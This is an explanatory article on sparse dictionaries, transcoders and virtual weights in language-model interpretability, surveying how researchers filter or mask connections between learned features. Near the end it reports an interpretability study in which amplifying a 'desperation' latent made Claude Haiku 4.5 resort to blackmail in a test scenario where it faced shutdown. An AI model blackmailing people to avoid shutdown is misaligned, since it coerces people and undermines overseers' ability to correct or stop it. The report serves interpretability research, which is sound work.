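# Limiting which earlier features each sparse dictionary latent can depend on in language models

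## What a connection between two learned features is

A language model turns text into vectors of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the intermediate numbers represent and how each layer computes them from the previous ones. One of its main tools is the sparse dictionary, an auxiliary network that researchers train on the model's internal activity. Its units, called latents, often respond to something a person can name, such as Polish surnames or the word "digital". What a latent appears to represent is called a feature.

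Naming latents does not explain how earlier ones combine to produce later ones. With ordinary dictionaries, the explanation is usually unwieldy because each latent depends slightly on a very large number of earlier latents. A possible remedy is to train the dictionaries so that each latent can depend on only a few earlier ones, and on the same few for every text. The direct evidence for this remedy is thin, chiefly a single preliminary study of a model with 70 million parameters, but the idea can be stated exactly in a line of algebra. That line requires a definition of a connection between two latents, which is based on how a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, adds together the outputs of its layers.

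### How a transformer adds things up

For every token position a transformer carries one vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as an embedding of the token. Each layer then computes something from it and adds the result back:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

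The attention layer has several heads, indexed by $h$, and each head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. The 70-million-parameter model belongs to Pythia, a family of small open models. These models compute attention and the MLP in parallel from the same input, but still add up the outputs.

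Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the embedding plus every layer output so far. Each layer reads from the stream through one linear map and writes to it through another. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that multiplying an earlier layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix therefore gives coefficients that connect the two directly, however many layers lie between them. They called these products virtual weights.

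They also pointed out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The prevailing account is that models use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions. A space holds only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some feature directions have to overlap, and this overlap is the source of most of the difficulty with connections. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a readout along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping feature that is active.

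### Three kinds of dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector $x$ from inside the model and rebuilds it from a few latents. In the version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the formulas are

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Each latent has a row in the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and a column in the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. The dot product of its encoder row with the (shifted) input is the latent's pre-activation. TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder adds up the columns of those $k$ latents, each scaled by its activation. Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. Earlier SAEs used a ReLU, which zeroes only negative values, and relied on a penalty on the sum of the activations to keep most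 latents off. That penalty also shrinks the activations that should be kept. The number of active latents on a token is called L0, and with TopK it is $k$. An SAE can have far more latents than its input has dimensions. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

An SAE describes what a vector contains. A transcoder describes what an MLP layer does. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

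$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and train it to bring $\text{TC}(x)$ close to $\text{MLP}(x)$, again with a penalty on the activations. The equations hardly differ from those of a ReLU autoencoder, and only the target has changed. For circuits the change matters a good deal. Suppose one trains an SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and asks how a latent in the first affects a latent in the second. The effect runs through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its size changes with the text. Dunefsky and colleagues give the case of an input latent for Polish surnames that proves important for some output latent on one sentence. That finding leaves open whether English surnames would also have set off the output latent, or whether there are sentences where the Polish surname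 appears and the output latent stays silent. A transcoder takes the place of the MLP and so carries the computation across the nonlinearity in one step. It seems to cost little in legibility: in a blind comparison on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an SAE.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a latent contribute to more than one layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, define it by

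$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the estimate of that layer's MLP output, and JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise. Each CLT latent takes its input at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP and for every later one. This makes circuits shorter. On a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step chain consisting entirely of latents for Copenhagen, which the CLT collapsed into latents at layer 1. However, the original model may have carried out those seven steps, in which case the CLT's circuit is simpler than the model's actual mechanism.

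### The virtual weight between two latents

Take a downstream dictionary whose input $x$ is the sum of several upstream outputs $y_u$, one for each attention or MLP layer so far, with the token embedding counted among them. Suppose that each of these outputs has a dictionary of its own. Every dictionary makes some error $e_u$, so, leaving out the biases,

$$y_u = W^{u}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{u} + e_u$$

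The downstream pre-activations are $h = W_{\text{enc}}\,x$. Substituting the sum for $x$ gives

$$h = \sum_u \underbrace{W_{\text{enc}}\,W^{u}_{\text{dec}}}_{V^{u}}\;a^{u} \;+\; W_{\text{enc}}\sum_u e_u$$

The matrix $V = W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{down}}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{up}}$ holds the virtual weights between the latents of two dictionaries. Its entry $V_{ij}$ is the dot product of downstream latent $i$'s encoder vector and upstream latent $j$'s decoder vector. If upstream latent $j$ has activation 3 and $V_{ij}$ is 0.4, it adds 1.2 to the pre-activation of $i$. In a CLT, an upstream latent adds several decoder vectors to the residual stream before the downstream layer, so the dot product uses their sum.

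So the input to a downstream latent is a weighted sum of upstream activations plus a term for reconstruction error. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that the activation $a_j$ depends on the text, while $V_{ij}$ depends only on trained weights and is the same for every text. The error term does not separate as cleanly. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, the preliminary study of the 70-million-parameter model, Jacob Drori (2025) derives the same equation and hopes that the error is small and unimportant. In practice it can be large. Anthropic's biggest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents and still left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.

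### Why attention and layernorm have to stand still

The derivation assumed that the downstream dictionary receives a plain sum of upstream outputs. Two parts of a transformer break that assumption.

One is layer normalisation, or layernorm, which rescales the stream before a layer uses it. The scale depends on the whole vector, so every upstream latent affects how much all the others count. The other is attention. The output of a head at position $t$ is

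$$\sum_{s} A_{ts}\,W_O W_V\,x_s$$

where $s$ runs over the current and earlier positions and $A_{ts}$ says how strongly position $t$ attends to position $s$. The matrix $W_O W_V$ is fixed, and this part of the head is linear. The attention pattern $A$, however, comes from multiplying the streams at two positions together and passing the products through a softmax, an exponential function that makes the weights sum to one. Doubling an upstream activation can therefore change where the head attends, and its effect need not double.

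The standard fix is to run the original model on the text, record the attention patterns and layernorm scales, and from then on treat them as constants. With this freezing, an upstream latent $j$ at position $s$ contributes to a latent $i$ at position $t$, by way of one head, the amount

$$\frac{A_{ts}}{n}\;\big(w_{\text{enc},i} \cdot W_O W_V\,w_{\text{dec},j}\big)\;a_j$$

with $n$ for the layernorm scale. The bracket is a virtual weight again, now one for each head, and it too is the same for every text. The text sets the fraction in front and the activation behind. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the same method to a model that takes images as well as text, describes the result as a model that is locally linear around the given input. The nonlinearity that survives between one latent and the next is the dictionary's own activation function.

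Freezing the attention patterns makes the arithmetic work, but it leaves out why a head attends to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Their method traces this to the earlier token "Sally", which is correct but nearly useless, because it doesn't explain why a head attended to the word that had followed "Aunt" before. That step happens in the attention pattern, which the method takes as given. Any account of connections that freezes attention has this gap, even when the connections are sparse.

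### Circuits for one prompt and circuits for all of them

A feature circuit is a graph of latents and their connections, proposed to explain a computation. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), transcoders support two kinds of circuit, a graph for a single prompt and a map derived from the weights alone.

Anthropic's attribution graphs are the best-known example of the local kind. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues run a prompt through the model, freeze the attention patterns and layernorm scales, and replace the MLPs with the CLT. They add the CLT's reconstruction errors back as constants so that the outputs match the original model's exactly on that prompt. The graph's nodes are the active latents, token embeddings, errors and candidate next tokens. An edge from $s$ to $t$ has the value $A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, which is the source's activation times its total weight onto the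 target through every linear path, so the edges into a latent sum to its pre-activation. (Here $A$ denotes an edge, not the attention pattern.) Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning cuts the number of nodes by about a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed latents that promote the first letter of each word, and these feed a latent for saying "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the latents for "Digital" in the original model, the later latents for saying "DA" weakened, as expected from the graph. But the graph describes only that prompt, so it does not list the other things that could activate the "DAG" latent, or the contexts in which "Digital"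 would not activate it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a locally valid graph falls short of their ideal of "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid".

A global circuit would drop the activations and keep the virtual weights. This works in a narrow enough domain. Between latents that were active on at least ten of 10,000 two-digit addition problems, the virtual weights in Anthropic's models were mostly readable. For example, latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed a latent for numbers that end in 5. Outside such domains, the researchers found global connections hard to understand. Many of the largest virtual weights of a latent for saying the name of a game connected it to latents with no visible relation to games.

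The main problem is interference weights. Millions of latents share a stream with a few thousand dimensions, so their encoder and decoder vectors overlap even when the features are unrelated, and any overlap is a nonzero virtual weight. Two latents that are never active on the same text can have a large virtual weight between them. These weights don't matter on a single prompt, because an inactive latent has zero activation and so its edges are zero. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference was the primary motive for working with attribution graphs.

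*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes one of these weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. When the current token is "IN", the largest virtual weight on the direct path from that token to the output raises the logit for "utions" as the next token. In the training text "utions" never follows "IN", so any effect this weight has on the prediction makes it worse. Both ends of the connection are tokens rather than learned features, so a badly trained dictionary can't be the cause.

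Keeping only the large weights does not isolate the real connections either. In the more realistic of Olah and colleagues' toy models, real and interference weights overlap in size, and Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights across the whole range of magnitudes. Anthropic had earlier reweighted each virtual weight by how strongly the two latents are active together, which brings many sensible connections to the top. *Circuit Insights* objects that the result depends on the text used to collect the statistics.

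### The long tail of weak connections

Ordinary training does not push virtual weights towards zero, although doing so would reduce interference. The loss of an SAE or a transcoder has a term for reconstruction and some pressure towards few active latents, but neither includes $V$. Chance overlaps are also rarely zero. Two random unit vectors in 512 dimensions, the width of the small Pythia model, typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in absolute value. With thousands of latents on either side, nearly every pair therefore gets a weak connection.

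A made-up example shows why one can't ignore weak connections. On some token, one upstream latent contributes 1.2 to the pre-activation of a downstream latent, and forty other active latents contribute 0.02 each. Together the forty contribute 0.8, which is 40 per cent of the total of 2.0. Removing any one of them changes the total by only 1 per cent, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that none matters. Removing all forty lowers the pre-activation to 1.2, which turns the downstream latent off if its threshold is 1.5.

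Forty is a modest number, since Anthropic's largest CLTs averaged 88 active latents per token in the 18-layer model and 235 in Haiku. The example assumes the weak contributions all have the same sign. With random signs, forty contributions of 0.02 would mostly cancel, leaving about 0.13. Real contributions fall somewhere between these two cases, and may mostly share a sign when the upstream latents respond to related aspects of the same passage. Drori describes the usual result as a long tail of slight sensitivities that can add up to a large effect.

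A different forty latents may be active on the next token. The list of inputs that matter on any one token then has 41 entries, but the list for all texts keeps growing. A hundred tokens with no overlap between their weak inputs would add 4,000 entries. A latent can therefore have a short explanation on every prompt but no short explanation that covers all texts.

Latents in ordinary dictionaries have somewhat concentrated effects. Gao and colleagues removed SAE latents one at a time in GPT-2 small and measured what share of the next-token scores changed over a window of 16 tokens. The effective share was 10 to 14 per cent, against 60 per cent for removing single coordinates of the residual stream. But GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so even 10 per cent is some 5,000 tokens. The study also measured effects only on the output, not on other latents.

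Turner and colleagues give a better idea of how dense the connections are. Their tiny transformer has 2.9 million parameters but roughly 331 million virtual weights. Deleting the 70 per cent of these weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit in which the loss is measured), so most of the tail was dispensable. Yet nearly half of the weights in a random sample helped the predictions on average, if only slightly, and they estimate that tens of millions would remain to interpret in a single-layer model. They doubt that a better way of ranking the weights would help much, and suspect that the problem lies in the set of features. If they are right, filtering alone won't produce a readable global circuit, and the dictionaries have to change.

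### A fixed and small set of inputs

The constraint at issue changes them in a particular way. Give each virtual weight matrix $V$ a mask $M$ of the same shape, a table of zeros and ones, and compute the downstream latents from

$$a^{\text{down}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_u \big(M^{u} \odot V^{u}\big)\,a^{u}\Big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\sigma$ is the dictionary's activation function. Where $M_{ij}$ is 1, latent $i$ has a connection to latent $j$. Where it is 0, latent $j$ contributes exactly nothing to the pre-activation of $i$, on any text. A connection in this sense is input-independent, meaning present always or never. The constraint asks that each row of the masks contain few ones, and in Drori's version the masks are learned together with the dictionaries. Strictly, what it limits is the pre-activation, since under TopK a latent also has to beat its rivals in the same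 dictionary to stay on.

C is the typical number of connections per latent, where each connection is to an upstream latent it can depend on. C is easy to confuse with L0, the number of latents active on a token, but C doesn't change with the text. A latent with ten connections may have two active inputs on one token and none on the next, but it can never depend on an upstream latent outside those ten.

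A looser requirement would be that only a few upstream latents matter much on each token, though the few can differ between tokens. Jacobian SAEs work towards this by penalising the derivatives of later latents with respect to earlier ones. In the example with the forty weak inputs, such a penalty would shrink the 0.8 without forbidding any particular connection, so the list for all texts could stay long.

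Leo Gao's note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes three meanings of "sparse". Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally. SAEs and transcoders have it by design. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most others. Activation sparsity does not guarantee this: two dictionaries of 4,096 latents each can have only 16 active latents apiece on every token and still have nearly 17 million nonzero virtual weights between them. Weight sparsity means that most of the model's own weights are zero. It implies circuit sparsity if we treat the model's neurons and residual stream coordinates as the features. Gao considers weight sparsity the most straightforward way to ensure that no interference weights remain, but says it comes "at a terrible cost", since weight-sparse transformers are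 very expensive to train. Masked dictionaries aim for circuit sparsity in a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

### The case for few inputs

The usual argument for sparse connections is an analogy with computer code. Lucy Farnik (2025), introducing *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, compares each latent to a small Python function with one output. A function with five arguments is easy to understand, but one that actually uses tens of thousands is nearly impossible to follow. Drori makes the same comparison with ten inputs and ten thousand. Farnik also argues that understanding anything requires breaking it into parts that each relate to only a few others, so if no description of a language model has sparse connections, interpretability is "almost certainly doomed". On this view, handing the work to a stronger AI would not help, because its explanation would be just as dense.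 Farnik calls this part of the argument speculation backed by intuition, and claims only that sparse connections are necessary for understanding, not that they are sufficient.

The analogy is less persuasive for weighted sums than for arbitrary functions. If all three hundred of a latent's inputs represent animals, "responds to animals" is a fair summary even though the list is long. Anthropic's researchers rely on this when they merge related latents by hand into "supernodes", such as one made from three latents that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. But the merging is laborious, and they suspect that it loses information. The number of connections also depends on how finely the dictionary divides features, so the same computation can look sparse with one dictionary and dense with another.

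It is harder to say whether the weak connections belong in the explanation at all. Farnik's hopeless function really uses all its arguments. But if the weak connections are interference, a description can omit them without losing anything the model learned to do. Olah and colleagues think alignment work can probably set interference mostly aside, though they aren't fully convinced. They mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. If so, weak connections that have little effect on ordinary text would have a large effect on text chosen by an attacker.

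## Finding fixed connections after the dictionaries are trained

The easiest way to get a short, fixed list of inputs for each latent is to keep two existing dictionaries unchanged and look for a sparse, input-independent table of coefficients linking their latents. One can fit the coefficients by regression, predicting the downstream activations from the upstream ones, or start from the virtual weights and remove those that look like interference.

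### Fitting a sparse map across an MLP

Logan Riggs and colleagues tried regression in 2023 on a version of Pythia-70M. They had SAEs for the residual stream just before each MLP and for the MLP's output, with latent activations $F_1$ and $F_2$ respectively. They wanted a matrix $W$ with few large entries such that $F_2 \approx W F_1$, so that each output latent would be approximately a weighted sum of a few input latents.

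An MLP is nonlinear, so they first checked how much accuracy a linear map loses. In each of five layers, they trained four maps to minimise squared error: a matrix, a matrix followed by a ReLU, a small MLP, and a small MLP followed by a ReLU. The final ReLU made little difference, but the MLP's hidden layer helped, especially in layers 2 and 5.

That was the average over all latents. For each latent separately, Riggs and colleagues subtracted the small MLP's loss from the linear map's loss and scaled the difference by the size of the layer's activations. They counted the latent as linear if the result was below 0.001, and most latents were. They call this threshold "sort of arbitrary" and suggest a better way to set it, by adding noise to a layer until the model's predictions get worse to see how much error it tolerates. Farnik later reported a similar near-linearity for Jacobian SAEs.

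The threshold may also be too easy to meet for rare latents. If the loss is an average over all tokens, a latent with activation 0.5 on one token in a thousand has a mean square of 0.00025, so a map that always predicted zero would pass. The write-up doesn't report the model's next-token loss with the linear map in place of the MLP, which would have been the most direct test.

For the latents that passed, they retrained $W$ with a penalty on the sum of its absolute entries:

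$$\|F_2 - W F_1\|^2 + \alpha \|W\|_1$$

A larger $\alpha$ pushes more entries towards zero and makes the fit worse. They tried values from $10^{-7}$ to 100, saw the trade-off turn at about $10^{-3}$, and settled on $8 \times 10^{-4}$ to fit slightly better. One of the output latents in layer 1 then had the formula

$$0.26\,a_{\text{former}} + 0.23\,a_{\text{old}} + 0.10\,a_{\text{young}}$$

where each input latent responds to the word in its subscript. A token is only one of these words at a time, so usually one term is nonzero, and any one of them is enough to activate the output latent. With an input activation of 4, "former" gives 1.04, "old" gives 0.92 and "young" gives 0.40. On real text "young" did activate the output latent about half as strongly as the other two words. Riggs and colleagues read the formula as a weighted OR.

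Another latent in the same layer had a negative coefficient:

$$0.68\,a_{\text{said}} - 0.21\,a_{\text{said after a quotation}}$$

The first input (A) responds to "said" and similar words in many contexts, and the second (B) responds to the same words shortly after a quotation. When the researchers deleted the quotation mark from a text, B weakened, as expected. The output latent responds to "said" where no quotation comes before it, so the researchers read the formula as "A and not B".

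The logic is only approximate. If both inputs have activation 1, the sum is 0.47, and it falls to zero only when the second input is more than three times as active as the first. The interpretation works partly because the first input is seldom active after a quotation anyway.

The latents that failed the linearity test were much harder to explain, and the researchers had to use the map with a hidden layer for them. Of the twenty worst in layers 1 to 4, ten were outlier features, which have very high activations on the first tokens of a text and on its first full stop or line break. The worst latent in layer 4 had 112 weights above 0.1 from the hidden layer, against a median of 9. About 80 per cent of the hidden units in layer 1 had a clear meaning, but of 30 inspected in layer 3, the researchers judged only one to respond to a single recognisable thing, and 11 were practically never active.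 Penalising the hidden activations too, which amounts to putting another SAE between the two SAEs, did not help much.

### Predictors and causes

In the same exercise on attention layers, a linear map predicted many of the output latents from the current token's latents alone. This is odd because, in a 200-token text with about 20 active latents per token, attention at the last position can draw on about 4,000 activations, and the map used only about 20. The heads involved may mostly attend to the current token, or the current token's latents may tend to occur alongside whatever attention brings in from other tokens.

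Regression can't distinguish these cases. Riggs and colleagues say that their map is correlational, and that finding causes would take gradients or interventions. I think the penalty on $W$ makes this worse, as it would in any sparse regression, because when two upstream latents are nearly always active together, it tends to keep one and drop the other regardless of which one the model uses.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, had the same difficulty on a larger scale. They compared every pair of SAE latents in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, more than six billion pairs, over ten million tokens. One of their measures, necessity, is how often the upstream latent is active when the downstream one is. A latent for Estonia in layer 2 had a necessity of at least 0.999 with two latents in layer 1, one for the Baltic region and one for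 place names, especially Estonian ones. They liken this to an AND gate. In a real AND gate, the two inputs together would also be enough to activate the output, which necessity does not measure.

Many of the strongest links that Balcells and colleagues found joined copies of the same feature. For example, a chain of latents for panic and fear ran from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of at least 0.96 between consecutive latents. This suggests the feature persists in the residual stream, but it doesn't explain how the model computed it. When they set upstream latents to zero and measured the change downstream, the correlations were only weakly related to the causal effects.

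### Filtering virtual weights by co-activation

Virtual weights describe direct effects, so they don't have this problem. They suffer from interference instead, and the usual filter for it is co-activation. Ameisen and colleagues give two versions. With $i$ for the downstream latent and $j$ for the upstream one, they are

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_i > 0)\,a_j\big]\,V_{ij}, \qquad V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i]}\,V_{ij}$$

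Expected residual attribution (ERA) averages $j$'s contribution to $i$ over all tokens, counting only those where $i$ is active. Target-weighted ERA (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens where $i$ is strongly active, because weak activations often have mixed meanings. Both cover only the direct path through the residual stream and omit anything attention heads carry between positions.

If two latents have a virtual weight of 0.5 but are never active together, their TWERA is zero and the connection drops out, as it should if the weight is interference. TWERA also reorders the remaining connections. A virtual weight of 0.05 gives a TWERA of 0.15 when the upstream latent's average activation, weighted by the downstream latent's activation, is 3. A weight of 0.5 gives only 0.1 when that average is 0.2. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values.

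WeightLens, a method from *Circuit Insights*, selects connections without co-activation statistics by keeping only virtual weights at least three standard deviations from the mean. Each latent takes candidate trigger words from the upstream latents these weights connect it to, and the researchers then run the model on each word and keep those that activate the latent. This check is needed because, if virtual weights followed a normal distribution, a dictionary with 16,000 latents would supply about twenty positive outliers by chance. WeightLens descriptions match or beat those written by a language model for latents that respond to particular words, but the weights alone can be misleading for latents that depend on context.

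### Connections that switch a latent off

Filtering by co-activation misses inhibitory connections. If an upstream latent reliably turns a downstream one off, the two are never active together, so $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]$ is zero and the filter discards the connection along with the interference. Such connections can be important. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found that latents for known people and things suppress latents for declining to answer. An explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan has to include that suppression.

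Ameisen and colleagues looked for unused weights among the connections of 1,000 latents in their 18-layer model, using about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined latents that were never active together. This suggests that those weights are interference, unless the sample missed the texts where the connections matter. The same finding is ambiguous for a large negative weight, because a latent that effectively inhibits another would also never be active with it.

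One can resolve the ambiguity by computing what the latent's activation would have been without the connection. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* does this by subtracting the upstream contribution from the pre-activation and applying the activation function again. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1 and a pre-activation of 0.5, which includes a contribution of −2 from an inhibitor. The latent is off, so a score based on co-activation is zero. Without the inhibitor, the pre-activation would be 2.5 and the latent would be on, so the counterfactual score is large.

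The score helped explain a latent in the one-layer model that is strongly active on line breaks in code. The latent's largest positive weights came from position in the text and were misleading, because a second path through attention nearly cancelled them. Its most effective weights included negative ones from spaces and other whitespace. Attention gives spaces and line breaks similar input in code, and the negative weights stop the latent from responding to the spaces.

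### What researchers get from the filtered weights

Global weights have been most useful for choosing which connections to investigate. In Haiku, they showed a latent for harmful requests receiving input from latents for many specific kinds of harm. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tested such weights, though in image models. They trained ordinary CLTs on three vision transformers and multiplied each virtual weight by how often its two latents are active together. For each of 50 image classes, they fixed the ten upstream latents with the largest weights at their average activations.

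| Latents fixed at their average | CLIP | DINO | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by raw virtual weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by co-activation alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by both together | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The numbers are classification accuracies. In all three models, combining virtual weights with co-activation picked out more important latents than using either alone, so the virtual weights carry information that co-activation lacks. But the test removes whole latents, so it doesn't establish that any particular connection works as the graph shows or that the omitted connections are unimportant.

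In language models, the most practical use so far comes from a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) on steering, which means raising or lowering a latent's activation while the model runs. Two CLT latents generally responded to the word "green" and related contexts, and both promoted green-related words. Both were also active on the same token of the question "What is the color of grass?", but lowering one changed the answer from green to red, while lowering the other had no effect. Their downstream connections, ranked by TWERA, explained the difference. The effective latent fed latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the other fed latents for the hexadecimal codes that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green instead, lowering the second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

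To test whether this generalises, Anthropic assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. Only one latent in each group steered the model on a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates. A score of 0 means the right latent was ranked first, and random guessing averages 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most activated each latent, 0.446 when also given the output words each latent promotes, 0.381 when given the downstream connections instead of the output words, and 0.355 when given all three. In a group of four, the drop from 0.457 to 0.355 moves the right latent from an average position of about 2.4 to about 2.1. Anthropic calls the improvement modest, and ten groups is a small sample.

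The same method picked out one of several "desperation" latents as likely to affect behaviour. Raising that latent made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario where it faced shutdown, while raising the other candidates had no effect. A list of the strongest connections is enough to find such a latent, even if the list leaves out many weaker connections. Explaining everything a latent depends on requires those weaker connections to be few or safe to ignore.

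### The features stay as they are

Filtering can shorten the tail, but many connections remain. In the one-layer model, Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90 per cent of the total benefit from helpful weights would require about 2.4 per cent of the virtual weights, or some 8 million connections. That is nearly three times the number of parameters in the transformer. Keeping 99 per cent of the benefit would require 13.6 per cent of the virtual weights.

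Regression and filtering leave the encoder and decoder vectors unchanged, so the number of connections a computation needs depends on features that were chosen for another reason. If the upstream SAE in Riggs's example had forty narrow latents for "old" (old buildings, old friends and so on) instead of one general latent, the output latent would need forty connections instead of one. A stronger penalty on $W$ could remove some of them, but the output latent would then miss those uses of the word.

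Training the dictionaries differently can concentrate the virtual weights on fewer targets. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train each layer's dictionary to predict the active latents of the next layer's dictionary, working backwards from the output. They measured the share of a latent's total absolute outgoing virtual weight that goes to its five largest targets in the next layer. Across eight language models, this share was 0.20 to 0.24 for ordinary SAEs, 0.32 to 0.36 for CLTs, and about 0.5 for their method. Extra training with the usual reconstruction objective produced a much lower share than their method, so the new objective accounts for most of the gain.

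Kaneko and colleagues caution that the measure overlaps with what their method optimises. It also covers outgoing weights, whereas C counts incoming ones, and about half of the weight still goes to targets outside the top five. Their training encourages weight to concentrate on a few connections but doesn't forbid any. The masks in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* do forbid connections, and because Drori trains them together with the dictionaries, the features can adapt to the few inputs they are allowed. A mask can also keep a negative weight if removing it would harm the reconstruction. But for larger models, Drori proposes first choosing candidate connections by co-occurrence, which could lose inhibitory connections just as the filters do.

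## Learned masks that limit which earlier latents each latent can read

Jacob Dunefsky, the first author of the transcoder paper, tried the most direct way of training for few connections, which is to penalise the virtual weights themselves. Dunefsky took an SAE for the output of an MLP and trained a transcoder for the same MLP with an extra term in the loss:

$$\lambda\,\big\|W^{\text{SAE}}_{\text{enc}}\,W^{\text{TC}}_{\text{dec}}\big\|_1$$

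This is the sum of the absolute virtual weights from the transcoder's latents to the SAE's, times a constant. Driving most of these weights to zero would have given each SAE latent a short, fixed list of inputs. The results were poor, as many transcoder latents responded to several unrelated things and the connections were "somewhat bizarre-looking". Dunefsky paused the work but thought a few changes might still make it succeed. The account is too short, at one paragraph and one graph, to tell what went wrong.

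Any penalty of this kind has a geometric limit, whether or not that was the cause here. A virtual weight is zero only if the downstream latent's encoder vector is perpendicular to the upstream latent's decoder vector. In 512 dimensions, a vector can be perpendicular to at most 511 others, unless the others happen to lie in a smaller subspace. With 4,096 upstream latents, at least 3,585 of the virtual weights will therefore be nonzero. The penalty can shrink these weights but can't make them zero. Halving a decoder vector and doubling the latent's activation also lowers the penalty, because it halves the virtual weights without changing the output. The usual penalty on activations discourages this, but the two penalties then conflict.

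A mask avoids both problems. It sets chosen virtual weights to exactly zero however much the vectors overlap, and the penalty for a connection is the same whether its weight is large or small. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Drori credits Jannik Brinkmann and Logan Riggs, who ran the regressions on Pythia-70M, with suggesting that the masks be learned during training instead of estimated at the start.

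### Two passes through the same dictionaries

Drori gives each layer of the model two dictionaries, a CLT and an SAE that reconstructs the output of the attention layer. The SAE represents that output as latents with their own connections. Anthropic's attribution graphs have no attention SAEs and instead treat attention as a frozen path from one CLT latent to another.

The dictionaries run in two modes. In the vanilla pass, each one receives a real activation from the original model and reconstructs its target in the ordinary way, with no limit on connections. The second pass, which Drori calls sparsely-connected mode, uses the same encoders and decoders but hides the model's activations from them. Each latent instead gets a sum of contributions from the upstream latents that its mask allows:

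$$\tilde a^{d} = \sigma\Big(W^{d}_{\text{enc}}\,x_0 + \sum_{u}\big(M^{ud}\odot V^{ud}\big)\,\tilde a^{u}\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the downstream dictionary, $u$ runs over the upstream ones, and the tilde marks values from the masked pass. The vector $x_0$ is the residual stream before the first layer, and $\sigma$ is TopK. The equation omits biases and layernorm scales. It applies when $d$ is a CLT, and attention SAEs need a longer formula.

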